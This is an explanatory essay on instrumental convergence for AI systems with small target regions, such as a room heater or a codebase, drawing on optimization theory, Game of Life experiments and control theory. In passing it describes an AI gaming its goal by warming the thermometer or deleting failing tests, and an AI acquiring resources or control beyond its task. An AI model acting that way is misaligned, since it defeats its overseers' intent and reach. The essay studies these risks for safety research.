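# Local goals and distant influence: does an AI with a small target region have reason to act beyond it?

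## What is a target region, and what counts as a threat from outside it?

An AI can have a goal that concerns only a small part of the world. One AI might have to keep a single room at 20 °C. Another might have to keep a program's codebase passing its automatic tests for faults. The first goal concerns only a few dozen cubic metres of air, and the second only some files and the machine that runs the tests. But events far away can cause either AI to fail. A storm two hundred kilometres away can bring down the power line that feeds the room's heater, and a stranger on another continent can publish a faulty new version of a library that the program loads.

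Instrumental convergence is the thesis that resources, safety and power are useful for very many different final goals, so agents with little else in common would have reason to seek them. This gives AI safety researchers a general reason to ask whether an AI with a goal about a small place would limit its activity to that place. If the thesis holds for such goals, an AI whose only goal is to warm a room has some reason to secure its electricity, and perhaps to deal with whatever endangers the supply. Judging whether the thesis holds for them requires a more exact idea of a goal than the everyday one.

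### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimizing systems without appeal to wishes or intentions. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends towards a small set of configurations from many starting points, and returns to that course after a perturbation, meaning a disturbance that moves it off course. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts. The small set it tends towards is its target set, and the configurations from which it reaches that set make up its basin of attraction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had earlier measured optimization by how improbable a result would be if no agent had preferred it. Flint instead looks at whether the system recovers from disturbances, which suits the case of a room that somebody wants to stay warm.

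His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x of 1 and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it computes the slope of that expression, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. The first slope is −4, so the estimate goes from 1 to 1.004, and later steps bring it closer to 1.41421. Suppose someone pauses the program halfway with a debugger and changes the estimate to 3. Most programs would crash or print nonsense after a change like this, but this one continues from 3 and moves back down towards 1.41421.

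Flint says the basin here is every number the computer can represent, but the basin of the code he prints is smaller. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2). Almost any positive number below about 15.8 leads to the right answer. But at 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once with the wrong result, and −1 leads to the negative root. If something overwrites the estimate with 30, the next value is about −78, and later values keep growing in magnitude and never return to the basin. The error doesn't affect Flint's definition, and these cases show what the edge of a basin looks like. Flint himself insists that every basin has an edge, and says that a system "dies" when pushed past it.

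A physical example is a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if something shoves it on the way. A barrier across the slope would stop it permanently. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Flint calls the combined system more robust because it can handle kinds of perturbation that gravity alone could not, such as the barrier, which the robot can lift the ball over. The system is also fragile in new ways. A cut wire or a single flipped bit in memory can disable the robot, and a flipped sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point.

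The same trade-off applies to the room. An unheated room drifts towards the outdoor temperature. With a heater and an AI to run it, the room tends towards 20 °C from a wide range of starting temperatures, but the AI's computer, which may be outside the building, is now one more thing that can break.

### Target, reach and origin

A target region is the part of space, or of a computer system, whose state decides whether the AI has succeeded. It differs from a target set, which consists of configurations, and a small target region can have a large target set. If the system under study is the whole world, the target set for the room contains every arrangement of the world in which that room is at 20 °C, regardless of conditions elsewhere. A goal with a small target region thus leaves the state of nearly everything unspecified. The AI gains nothing from changing distant places for their own sake,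 but it also loses nothing if it changes them.

People who call an AI "local" tend to confuse its target region with the region where it can act and the region where threats arise.

| Example | Target region | Reach of the agent's actions | Where disturbances begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room at 20 °C | The air in the room | The heater and a window motor; with an internet connection, anyone the AI can write to or pay | An open window, the weather, the power grid, the owner's finances |
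| Codebase | The source files and the machine that runs the tests | Whatever its passwords and network access allow | A colleague's edit, a new release of a library, an expired certificate, the hosting company |
| Ball with robot | The bottom of the valley | As much of the valley as the robot can get to | Barriers, shoves, faults in the robot |

An ordinary thermostat's reach is nearly the same as its target region, which is why calling its goal "local" sounds harmless. Giving the room AI an email account would extend its reach by thousands of kilometres, and disconnecting the heater would shrink its reach to almost nothing. Neither change would alter its target region or the weather outside.

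Flint gives an example in which the target region is far smaller than the system around it, though he uses it for another purpose. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer of that person's income, since nobody earns much without one. Flint answers by describing the whole system as the person "together with the whole human economy and world", and the target configurations as those with a high bank balance. A bank balance is a number in a ledger, which is about as small as a target region can be. We would still expect someone pursuing a high balance to act outside the bank.

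The target region has to be specified carefully. If the room AI's goal is that the thermometer read 20, then the target region is the thermometer, and the AI can meet the goal by putting a warm lamp beside it. Similarly, an AI whose goal is only that the tests pass can delete the ones that fail. In what follows, the room AI's goal is about the temperature of the air, and the coding AI's goal is about working code.

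An outside threat is a possible event that begins beyond the target region and would spoil the target unless something countered it. A hailstorm over an empty sea doesn't qualify because it spoils nothing, and neither does a heating element burning out in the room, because that begins inside. Outside threats can differ greatly in how hard they are to deal with. A loose fuse in the corridor is an outside threat to the room, and so is a solar storm that knocks out the grid. They can also begin near the region or far from it, whether distance is measured in metres or in links in a chain of software dependencies.

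### Closed chambers and open rooms

Flint defines optimizing systems as physically closed. To study people building a house, he imagines them in a closed chamber with food, sleeping quarters, lighting, a power source, the materials and a blueprint. His tree grows in a sealed region of 100 m × 100 m × 100 m, with fertile soil at the bottom and suitable air above. He reasonably wants to analyse complete systems, and to avoid mistaking an inert part that something external is pushing around for the thing that optimizes. But this means that his examples contain no outside threats. The builders don't depend on a landlord or outside suppliers, because everything they need is already in the chamber.

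Disturbances still occur in Flint's examples. Somebody removes a few walls at night, cuts a branch off the tree, or uses a debugger to interfere with the computer. The intruder has no location and takes no time to arrive, and neither the intruder nor the door is part of the system's configurations. The builders can therefore put the walls back in the morning, but they cannot lock the door or find out who keeps removing them. The examples explain recovery well, but they have no place for preventing disturbances at the source, so the question of whether a builder has reason to act outside the chamber cannot come up.

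Flint raises another problem with a sealed chamber. By the second law of thermodynamics, its power source eventually runs down and everything in it decays. He suggests either assuming an external power source or setting a finite horizon, a time up to which the system must tend towards its target set. Either is reasonable for his purpose, but for the room AI, assuming a guaranteed power supply ignores one of the most likely outside threats.

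Real rooms are open, and a simple model shows what that changes. Let x be the room's temperature in degrees Celsius, x_out the temperature outdoors, τ the number of hours in which an unheated room loses about 63% of its difference from the outdoors, and u the warming from the heater in degrees per hour. Then

dx/dt = (x_out − x)/τ + p·u

where p is 1 while the mains supply works and 0 when it fails. Take τ as 10 hours and a freezing day, with x_out at 0. The heater must supply 2 degrees per hour to hold the room at 20 °C. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 °C, the AI turns the heater up and the temperature climbs back. If the power fails, u no longer matters. The room is at about 12 °C after five hours and 7 °C after ten.

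If we define the system narrowly, as the room, the heater and the AI, then the power cut is a perturbation from outside, like the visitor in the night. It is an awkward one because it changes how the temperature behaves as well as, in time, the temperature itself. In terms of the ball, it tilts the valley. The narrow description works well enough if the power returns after an hour, since the room recovers. But if the power never returns, the system no longer tends towards 20 °C, and nothing inside the system explains why.

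If we draw the system widely, it includes the grid. The value of p is then part of the configuration, along with the power stations, the fallen line and the crew who might mend it. The failure is one more configuration, either inside the basin or outside it. If the crew is already on its way, the configuration is inside, because the system, left alone, will return to a warm room. If the utility has gone bankrupt and nobody is coming, whether the configuration is inside depends on what the AI would do. An AI that can order a generator or hire an electrician would bring the room back to 20 °C, but one that can only turn a dial would not. An action beyond the room can therefore keep a configuration in the basin.

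The two drawings show the same physical situation. A commenter on the essay made a similar point about one of Flint's own examples, a satellite in orbit. Flint says the satellite is not an optimizing system because it does not return to its old orbit after a nudge. The commenter replied that it does return if the system includes the small rockets that many satellites carry to correct their orbits. If the target is instead a heap of scorched junk on the ground, air resistance becomes part of the optimizing system and the rockets become the perturbation. This freedom in describing a system is a real weakness if the definition is meant to sort the world into optimizing systems and everything else. It does less damage to the idea of an outside threat, because the goal fixes the target region wherever the analyst draws the line around the system. But we can ask whether the room AI has reason to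 act on the grid only if the drawing is wide enough to include the grid.

### Goals of keeping things as they are

Both running examples are maintenance goals, meaning the AI has to keep a state as it is rather than reach it once. Another commenter on Flint's essay objected that the definition handles some of these goals badly. The example is a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and nothing matters to it after the first disturbance. If a piece falls over, the AI does not put it back. The system reaches the target only from configurations already in it, so the target set and the basin are the same. Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, so this AI does not count as part of an optimizing system.

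Flint uses this requirement to exclude the bottle cap, an example of Filan's. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, and some definitions of optimization would absurdly count it as an optimizer for doing so. Flint replies that the target set (water inside) is no smaller than the basin, and that a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Both points also apply to the chess guardian. But a capable guardian could respond differently to a burglar, a cat or a subsiding floor, whereas a cap only blocks one way out. A reviewer commenting on the essay identified what Flint's account leaves out, which is that an agent can steer towards its goal in a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, and that this takes learning as well as optimization.

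The commenter's preferred solution is to replace the target set with a utility function, which ranks every configuration from worse to better. Flint doubted proposals of this kind. He replied in the comments that for any system, someone can invent a ranking that the system happens to move up, so everything would count as optimizing. He wanted to keep the focus on systems that "get back on track" after a push.

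His own definition can cover the guardian if the system includes the surroundings. When a cat is on the windowsill, the pieces may all be in position but about to fall, so a competent guardian shuts the cat out. This moves the system from a larger set of configurations, in which the pieces are in place and there is some danger the guardian can stop, to a smaller set in which the pieces are in place and no danger is near. The guardian does the same whenever a new danger appears. The system therefore has a target set inside a wider basin, as the definition requires. But the target set now includes a condition on the cat, although the goal concerned only the board. Under this description, the guardian optimizes its surroundings, and it remains unclear how much of them it has to control, since a glass case over the board might be enough.

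The objection doesn't apply to the room AI in its usual form, because the AI can warm the room again after it gets cold. It would apply, as it does to the chess guardian, if the first moment below 19 °C counted as final failure, perhaps because the room stored a vaccine that spoils in the cold. The AI would have the same equipment, but warming the room afterwards would be worthless, so it could succeed only by preventing the first drop. Codebases have both kinds of goal. Failing tests can be made to pass again, but a leaked password can't become secret again, so an AI whose goal is to keep it secret can only do useful work before the leak.

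## How far away can a threat to a local target begin?

A goal about a small place involves two distances that people easily confuse. The first is how far somebody has to look to check whether the goal is met, which is a few metres for the room at 20 °C. The second is how far away the causes of success or failure can start, which for the same room may be the far end of the power grid, or the Sun.

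### How far one has to look

Adam Shimi's essay *Locality of goals* (2020) measures the checking distance. Shimi places the goal-directed system in a model of the world, such as a network of causes and effects. He then draws the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains everything needed to judge whether the goal is accomplished. The smaller the ball's radius, the more local the goal. If the goal is for the system's own sensor to read 23, the ball is hardly bigger than the system. If the goal is to keep a room at 23 °C, the ball must cover the room, and if it is to prevent every death from cancer, the ball must cover the world.

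The contrast between the sensor and the room comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was willing to credit even a thermostat with a few beliefs and desires but doubted that they were about heat. Someone could attach the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed with no change inside it. We can therefore only attribute to it a goal about the state of its sensor. If we added a camera, a position signal and some ability to reason about their output, the device would respond differently when moved to a water tank, and it would become more natural to say that its goal is about the heat in this particular room.

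Shimi combines this with a classification that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested to him. A goal can be about a system's input, like the simple thermostat's, or its output, like that of a robot that just twitches. It can also be about the system's internals, as when a very depressed person wants only to feel good, or about its environment, like most human goals. Many goals mix these types.

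If the model of the world includes time, the ball extends into the future as well. A robot that wants to twitch as much as possible in the next second has a more local goal than one that wants to twitch as much as possible for ever. But a goal can cover only a short time ahead of each moment and still have no end. Shimi's example is the goal of having an ice cream within four hours of every moment. Keeping a room at 20 °C is similar. The current air temperature determines whether the AI is succeeding now, but the AI has to keep succeeding until its horizon.

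Shimi wanted the measure because he expected different goals to cause different safety problems. A system with a goal about its own input might tamper with its sensor, while one with a goal about the environment might pursue resources and power. A summary of the essay in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, put this on a scale, predicting tampering for extremely local goals and resource acquisition for extremely nonlocal ones, such as making paperclips anywhere in the universe. A room is near the local end, but inferring that its AI has little reason to acquire anything also requires assuming that whatever can upset the room is nearby, and the size of the ball is no evidence for that.

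A long comment on *Locality of goals* raises several problems with the ball. One is that most goals have no fixed distance. If somebody moves the room to the other side of the continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a different galaxy, the AI has to look that far to check the temperature. The commenter expects that almost every goal about the environment will get the same score if such cases count. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to assign one number to a goal for all circumstances. It is less damaging if we consider only likely circumstances, since rooms are rarely moved.

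The ball also mixes up distance and size. A goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same score as a goal about the whole galaxy, because both need a ball of about the same radius. The commenter suggests measuring the two separately, which the idea of a target region already does, since the vase is a small target region wherever it stands. It is also unclear whose distance we should measure. Suppose we can see that a system has succeeded by reading a memory chip 30 cm from it, but the system itself has to consult another chip 200 miles away. The commenter prefers the 200 miles, since that is the distance over which the system will act.

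The objection about certainty matters more for the question of acting far away. An AI that needs to be 95% sure of the room's temperature can read one thermometer. To be surer, it might compare a second thermometer, then check that nobody has interfered with either, and then investigate the people who could have done so. The commenter's example is a goal of eating an ice cream with complete certainty. No search could settle that, because a magician or a virtual-reality machine might be producing the experience. The commenter would therefore give a distance only for a specified probability, and considers how much certainty a system will seek to be a safety question in its own right. If the commenter is right, a room AI that required very high certainty could start investigating things well beyond the walls before any threat to the room appeared.

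The same commenter argues that no goal is about the environment, since a system can only check its inputs, its internal state and its outputs. The commenter seems to confuse the evidence for something with the thing itself. A doctor who sees only test results is still treating the patient. The room AI's goal is about the air, so it has a reason to replace a thermometer that is stuck at 20.

### The causal past

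John Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) proposes thinking of agents as systems that steer things far from themselves. In the comments, Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to it, and suggested that in almost all cases it would end up steering distant things too, because nearby things are connected to the rest of the world. Wentworth disagreed, replying that if an agent doesn't care about distant things even as a means, he probably doesn't care about that agent, since it will keep to its own small part of the world. This is correct about agents that have no use for distant things, but it doesn't address Soto's question of whether there are many such agents.

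How far away a threat can begin depends partly on the target region's causal past, which is everything that could affect the region by a given time. An event outside the causal past cannot help or harm the target by that time, so an agent that knows this has nothing to gain for its target by preventing the event.

In Conway's Game of Life (Life), we can count the causal past exactly. Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all change together in steps. An on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. Since a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, influence travels at most one cell per step.

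Take a square target region of side n. Its present state depends on what was in the square one step ago, plus a border one cell wide on every side, which makes a square of side n + 2. That larger square depends on a square of side n + 4 a step earlier. After T steps, the target depends on a starting square of side n + 2T. The number of starting cells outside the target region that could affect it is therefore

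(n + 2T)² − n² = 4T(n + T)

For a target of 10 × 10 cells and a horizon of 100 steps, the starting square measures 210 × 210. The 100 target cells depend on 44,100 cells, 44,000 of them outside the target.

By the same formula, shrinking the target from 100 cells to one only reduces the number of outside cells that can interfere with it from 44,000 to 40,400. Keeping the 100-cell target but halving the horizon to 50 steps reduces the number to 12,000. When the horizon is long compared with the size of the target, making the target smaller does little to reduce how much of the world can interfere with it.

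These numbers are upper limits because they include every cell from which an influence could arrive at full speed, and the patterns that cross empty parts of the grid are slower. A glider, a five-cell pattern, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it covers 25 cells in 100 steps. *Conway's Game of Life*, a catalogue of patterns, lists a much larger one that travels at 17/45 of the maximum speed of one cell per step, which hobbyists call the "speed of light". It would cover about 38 cells in the same time. Many other patterns never move. To tell which of the 44,000 cells are worth worrying about, one has to know which patterns are moving.

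### What can reach the room in time?

On Earth, the speed of light hardly limits where a threat to the room can begin. Light takes less than a tenth of a second to travel the 20,000 km to the opposite side of the planet, and a little over eight minutes to arrive from the Sun. If the room AI's horizon is an hour, every place on Earth is in the room's causal past. But a factory fire in another hemisphere can cool the room only if something carries the effect there, and most carriers are much slower than light.

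A rough rule takes account of this. Suppose a disturbance travels at speed v and, once it arrives, needs r hours to do its damage. It can spoil the target within a horizon of H hours only if it begins within a distance of

v × (H − r)

A cold front that moves at 40 km/h and takes four hours to chill the room too much can spoil a 24-hour target only if it begins within 800 km of the room. For a one-week target, the limit is over 6,500 km, although few fronts last long enough to travel that far.

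The delay r can matter even when v is very large. In the freezing-day example, the room takes about half an hour to fall from 20 °C to 19 °C after the power fails. If 19 °C is the lowest acceptable temperature, a power failure in the last half hour before the horizon cannot prevent the target from being met, however close to the room it happens.

The main routes to the room look roughly like this:

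| Event | Where it can begin | What carries it | Time to arrive | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves the corridor window open | Next to the room | Moving air | Minutes | The gap under the door |
| A transmission line fails | Hundreds of kilometres away | The grid | Seconds to minutes | The socket |
| A cold front forms | A thousand kilometres away | The weather | About a day | Walls and windows |
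| A solar storm damages the grid | The Sun | Charged particles, then the grid | Usually one to three days | The socket |
| Fuel runs short | Another continent | Shipping and prices | Weeks to months | The socket, after a power cut or an unpaid bill |
| The owner sells the building | Wherever the owner is | People and contracts | Months | The door |

Distance is a poor guide to how soon a threat will affect the room. A power line that fails 500 km away affects it sooner than a cold front 50 km away. Similarly, an owner who wants the heating off might fly in tomorrow to do it, or phone someone in the corridor. The call would carry the instruction at almost the speed of light to a person three steps from the switch.

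If the AI has to keep the room warm only until this evening, it can ignore the events in the lower half of the table unless one is already under way. If it has to keep the same few dozen cubic metres of air warm for ten years, it can expect to face several of them.

### The routes into a codebase

Physical distance matters even less for the codebase, because a library release from another continent arrives as quickly as one from the next desk. It makes more sense to count the links between the program and a library. Suppose the program loads 20 libraries, each of those loads five others, and each of those loads five more. If none of them overlap, the program depends on 620 libraries, and its owners may never have heard of the people who maintain most of them. A fault three links away enters the program the next time the libraries are reinstalled, which might happen automatically every night.

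Developers often use fixed versions of their dependencies so that new releases aren't installed automatically. This blocks faulty updates, but somebody may still discover a security flaw in an old version and publish a way to exploit it. The files in the codebase haven't changed, but they are now much less safe because people outside know how to exploit the flaw.

The tests also need a machine to run on, which usually belongs to a hosting company. The machine needs electricity and cooling, so a failure of either can stop the tests. The company can also replace the operating system, raise its prices or go out of business.

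Credentials, such as the passwords, access keys and certificates that control who can do what, are a further weakness. A colleague might lose a laptop with a key on it. Or a certificate might expire on a date its issuer chose a year ago. In that case, nothing has to travel on the day the connection stops working. The threat began long before, so anyone who looked only for approaching disturbances would miss it.

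The codebase also depends on funding. If the company that owns it loses its largest customer, the company may stop paying for hosting some months later. Its directors may decide to abandon the product, rewrite it in another language or give the work to a different team. They can spend half a year reaching such a decision, even if it takes only a minute to carry out.

Many of these routes converge before they reach the codebase. A lost customer, a bank error and a rise in hosting prices can all lead to the same unpaid bill. The possible distant causes are practically unlimited, but they have fairly few entry points: the tool that installs libraries, the accounts with permission to change files, the network connection, and the machine and its power supply. It might therefore seem that an AI could guard these entry points and ignore the rest of the world.

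### What crosses the edge

A Markov blanket is a set of variables around a region such that, once we know their values, learning more about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside. The 10 × 10 square in Life has a simple one, the one-cell-wide border of 44 cells around it. Recording those cells at the start and after each of the next 99 steps gives 4,400 on-or-off values. With these and the square's starting state, someone can compute the square's state at step 100 and ignore the rest of the 44,000 outside cells. Recording the border only once is not enough, because an influence can cross it at any step.

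A commenter on *Locality of goals* argued that things outside a blanket are affected only by some summary of what is inside it, so an agent with a goal about the outside needs to control only that summary. Wentworth makes a related argument about distance. He calls two things far apart when many layers separate them in the network of causes, and points out that most detail about one is lost before it reaches the other. For example, his hair constantly bumps into air molecules, but at a distance almost nothing remains of this except summary quantities such as temperature and pressure.

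The same should hold for influences coming in. A storm 200 km away is extremely complicated, but it affects the room only through the outdoor temperature, the wind against the window, and whether the socket works. An AI that knew only those facts could deal with the storm quite well. Software is a harder case because computers copy files exactly. A stranger on another continent can choose every character of a new release, and the network will deliver all of them unchanged, including one that opens a security hole. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, a reader made a similar point about viruses, which are tiny but have large effects. Wentworth agreed that the physical size of an interaction is an imperfect guide to its importance.

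Every outside threat has to cross the edge of the target region, but the agent can't always stop it there. A Markov blanket specifies what one would need to know to predict the inside of the region, and an agent may know all of it and still be unable to change it. A power failure reaches the room as an absence of current. The AI can observe this at the socket, but no filter or lock there will produce electricity. A bulldozer also has to cross the wall, but the wall won't stop it. With software, a harmful release and a useful one often look alike at the point of entry, and refusing both would keep out repairs that the program needs.

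Defences at the edge can also wear out. *Life inside the game of life*, a discussion thread among Life hobbyists, includes an old proposal to protect a pattern from random debris by surrounding it with widely spaced blocks, which are 2 × 2 squares of cells that don't change unless something hits them. When a single glider hits a block, the collision releases no further gliders, so the blocks can absorb a few stray ones. But most collisions move or destroy the block, which leaves the pattern a little less protected. The poster who described the scheme wondered which arrangement would erode most slowly.

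### Can a small region steer a large one?

If guarding the edge may fail, an agent might try to control what lies beyond it. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asks whether something small can do this on a large scale. The paper describes a grid of 10³⁰ × 10³⁰ cells. We choose the starting state of a 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ square in one corner, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the grid, and the rest starts in a random state that we don't see. Can we choose the corner's state so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps? There is enough time, because an influence could cross the grid in about 10³⁰ steps.

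This target is as large as the world, unlike the room and the codebase, but the answer also matters for small targets. If a small pattern can take over its surroundings, then an agent with a small target could in principle remove threats at their source, and something that starts out tiny and very far away could one day take over the target.

Readers found cases in which success is impossible. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the far corner might happen to contain the same pattern rotated 180 degrees, with nothing in between. The grid would then stay symmetrical and could never show an upright face. Charlie Steiner imagined a rival in the grid trying to make a frowning face, in which case at least one of the two must fail. Flint therefore asks only for success in most random starts, though his essay sets the requirement at 99% in one place and 1% in another. He also notes that there are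 far more possible final grids than starting corners, so most final grids are out of reach. The target therefore has to be simple, and an approximate face has to count.

One way to succeed might be to build an AI in the corner, with sensors to examine the rest of the grid and some means of moving, growing and acting. Flint makes a stronger claim, which he calls the AI hypothesis, that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action recognizably like an AI's. An exploding star affects a vast region but doesn't control it, because it can't arrange that region into a chosen shape.

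The debate in the comments was mostly about debris. Oscar Cunningham, who knows the Life hobbyists' work, explained that a random region soon settles into "ash", a scattering of small patterns that sit still or repeat. An AI would have to clear this away before it could draw anything. Cunningham didn't expect the AI to meet rivals, and gave a rough calculation. A particular pattern of k cells has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of appearing at any given place, so a random grid of A cells should contain it somewhere if k is less than log₂ A. He took A to be 10¹²⁰ and got 398 cells, roughly a 20 × 20 square. The grid in the essay has only 10⁶⁰ cells, which gives 199 cells, or a 14 × 14 square. Either is almost certainly too small to contain anything clever. By contrast, many people who might interfere with a codebase already exist, and they can change their methods when a defence works.

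Nobody knew whether clearing the ash was possible. Cunningham had tried firing gliders into it along twenty neighbouring lanes, hoping to cut a wide path. The collisions produced more ash than they destroyed, and a spike of ash grew back towards the source of the gliders. Another commenter, JenniferRM, had tried this with the same result.

A narrower path had worked better some years earlier. In *Life inside the game of life*, a hobbyist called itaibn fired gliders down a single lane, one every 200 steps, and needed about 20 of them to lengthen the path by one cell. Some paths reached 10,000 cells. Firing every 1,000 steps also seemed to work, but firing every 100 or every 30 steps did not. As itaibn acknowledged, these were informal trials with much random variation and no statistical tests. In January 2015, after further experiments, itaibn withdrew an earlier claim that a method for widening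 the path looked promising.

Another poster in the thread doubted that any clearing method could be foolproof, and imagined a machine that sets off a small test explosion beside each place before using it. The machine treats a returning glider as a sign that the place is empty. Someone could design debris that sends back a false signal, and the machine would then start building on top of it. A machine whose purpose is to copy itself can tolerate many such failures, because its numbers grow as long as it fails less than half the time, but an agent that has to protect one particular room or codebase can't.

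After hobbyists ran new experiments in October 2021, Dave Greene wrote in a comment on Flint's essay that the technology for clearing the ash was still not entirely proven but looked much more likely to work than it had a year earlier. He thought it might let a very slow builder of smiley faces succeed more than 99% of the time.

If it does work, it may count against the AI hypothesis. A commenter called Gurkenglas sketched a plan that uses walls, long waits and repeated waves of gliders, and described it as a set of programmed responses, more like the AI in an ordinary computer game than a general intelligence. Cunningham replied that sensing is the difficult part, since a probe that hits something unexpected creates more debris. itaibn made the more general point that ash is much the same everywhere, so finding a way to clear it might take great ingenuity, but a fairly simple machine could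 then repeat the method across the whole grid. Flint replied that in our own universe, directing the future on that scale does seem to need intelligence. Both may be right, because our surroundings are far more varied than ash. A machine that repeats one procedure might clear a grid of random debris, but it would be little use for dealing with things as different as a bankrupt utility, a stolen password and a cold front.

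Our physics also differs from Life's in a way that matters for small targets. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted that our physical laws are reversible and conserve energy, while Life's are not. In Life, different starting grids can lead to the same later grid, so a pattern can erase disorder. Reversible laws never lose information this way. As another commenter, Ben, put it, bringing an unknown part of the world into a known state means scrambling something else that was in a known state. The agent therefore needs fuel, and it cannot use the same matter as both fuel and building material.

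In the Game of Life, a block that nothing hits stays the same forever without upkeep. A warm room on a freezing day constantly loses heat, so keeping it at 20 °C takes energy from outside. The AI could keep out a burglar or a draught without making the room colder, but if it cut off the power supply, the room would cool.

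## When can a target be held without acting beyond its edge?

Keeping a room warm on a freezing day takes energy from outside, but the AI controlling the room can usually get that energy without acting outside, by turning up the heater. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines and processes within limits, has an exact condition for when such local actions are enough.

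### Sets that a controller can hold

The condition depends on a robust controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, some available action keeps the next state in the set, whatever disturbance from a stated class occurs. A suitable action is then available from the next state too, so the process can be kept in the set for as long as it runs. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) reviews the literature on invariant sets and their use in designing control systems.

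*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) defines robust invariance in terms of the allowed states, the inputs available to the controller and the possible disturbances, so calling a set robustly invariant only makes sense if all three are specified. For example, an AI might be able to hold a room at 20 °C with a certain heater in Lisbon but not with the same heater in Oslo.

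Invariance is a stricter standard than Flint's, which lets an optimizing system leave its target set as long as it comes back. Under invariance, a system fails as soon as it leaves the set, even if it returns a minute later. This standard suits the room that stores a vaccine, where even a moment below 19 °C does permanent damage.

The AI can't always hold a state that is acceptable now. Just after a power failure the room may still be at 20 °C, but without a battery the AI can do nothing to keep it there. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses a standard procedure to find the states a controller can hold. The procedure starts with all the acceptable states and removes every state from which some disturbance could force the system out of the set at the next step, whatever the controller does. Some of the remaining states may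 have depended on the removed ones, so the procedure is repeated on the smaller set. From any state left after k rounds, the controller can keep the system in acceptable states for at least k steps. If a round leaves no states, no policy can hold the target indefinitely.

### The limits of the heater

Suppose the room loses 150 W of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and its heater can supply up to 3,000 W. At 20 °C inside and 0 °C outside, the room loses 150 × 20 = 3,000 W, which the heater can just replace, so the AI can hold 20 °C in cold weather down to freezing. At −10 °C outside, full power still keeps the room only 20 degrees warmer than the outdoors, so it settles at 10 °C. A cleverer AI couldn't make the room any warmer with the same heater, because the most it could do is run the heater at full power.

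An agent's control authority is the largest disturbance its actions can cancel. For this room on a cold day, it is a heat loss of 3,000 W. On a hot day the AI has much less, since a heater can't cool a room and opening the window doesn't help when it is 30 °C outside.

A less demanding target is easier to hold. If anything from 18 to 22 °C is acceptable, the AI can cope with −2 °C outside, because a room at 18 °C loses 3,000 W at that outdoor temperature. Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for how large a disturbance has to be before no policy can succeed. In the simplest case, let e be the deviation from the middle of the acceptable range, which changes at each step according to

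e_next = λe + u + w

where λ is the factor by which the deviation would grow or shrink in one step if left alone, u is the controller's correction and w is the disturbance. The deviation must stay within a in either direction, and the correction can be at most b in either direction. If b is less than λa, no policy can hold the target once disturbances in either direction can exceed

(1 − λ)a + b, when λ is below 1

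b/λ, when λ is 1 or more

In the room example, each step is one hour and the normal outdoor temperature is 10 °C, at which the heater runs at half power. About 90% of any deviation remains after an hour, so λ is 0.9. Turning the heater fully up or off changes the room's temperature by about one degree over the hour, so b is 1. With a = 2, the critical disturbance is 0.1 × 2 + 1 = 1.2 degrees per hour. The weather causes a disturbance of this size when it is 12 degrees colder than normal, or −2 °C, which matches the direct calculation.

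When λ is above 1, deviations grow by themselves, like the lean of a ruler balanced on a fingertip. Malicious code that copies itself to more machines every hour behaves the same way. In these cases the critical size doesn't depend on a. Accepting a wider range of states doesn't help, because a controller that can't stop a small deviation can't stop the larger one it becomes. For systems with many interacting quantities, the formulas give a size beyond which control is certain to fail, but smaller disturbances may also make it fail.

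A power cut removes the AI's control authority. Trodden and colleagues describe an attack with the same effect, in which the attacker always adds a disturbance that exactly cancels the controller's correction. How long the room stays warm then depends on how much heat it stores. Suppose it stores 5 MJ per degree. Almost all of that is in the walls, floor and furniture, since the air in a small room holds only about 1% of it. Dividing 5 MJ per degree by a heat loss of 150 W per degree gives a cooling time τ of about 9.3 hours, close to the ten hours assumed earlier. If the power fails when it is 0 °C outside, the room cools from 20 °C to 18 °C in about an hour. To keep it at 20 °C through a day without mains power, the AI would need 3 kW × 24 hours = 72 kWh of stored energy.

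The AI's guarantee therefore covers only a stated class of disturbances, here outdoor temperatures from 0 °C to 20 °C with the mains working throughout. The mains condition is easy to forget because a socket looks like part of the room. But on a freezing day 72 kWh has to come through that socket, most of it probably from power stations the AI has never had to consider. The AI can hold its target without acting outside the room, but it still depends on what other people do there.

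### Blocking and counteracting

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied the same problem in living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes an organism as having a few essential variables, such as temperature or blood volume, that must stay within limits for it to survive. Disturbances begin outside the organism, often far away, and a regulator stands between them and the essential variables. The regulator can be part of the body or something the organism uses, such as a rabbit's burrow.

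*An Introduction to Cybernetics* contrasts two extreme kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell passively blocks bites and blows, without any information about what is coming. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely and parry each attack. Both defences protect the same thing, and a skilful fencer has about as much blood after the duel as if he had not fought. Insulation protects the room the way a shell protects a tortoise, while a heater that an AI adjusts to the weather is more like the fencer. Most real defences combine the two.

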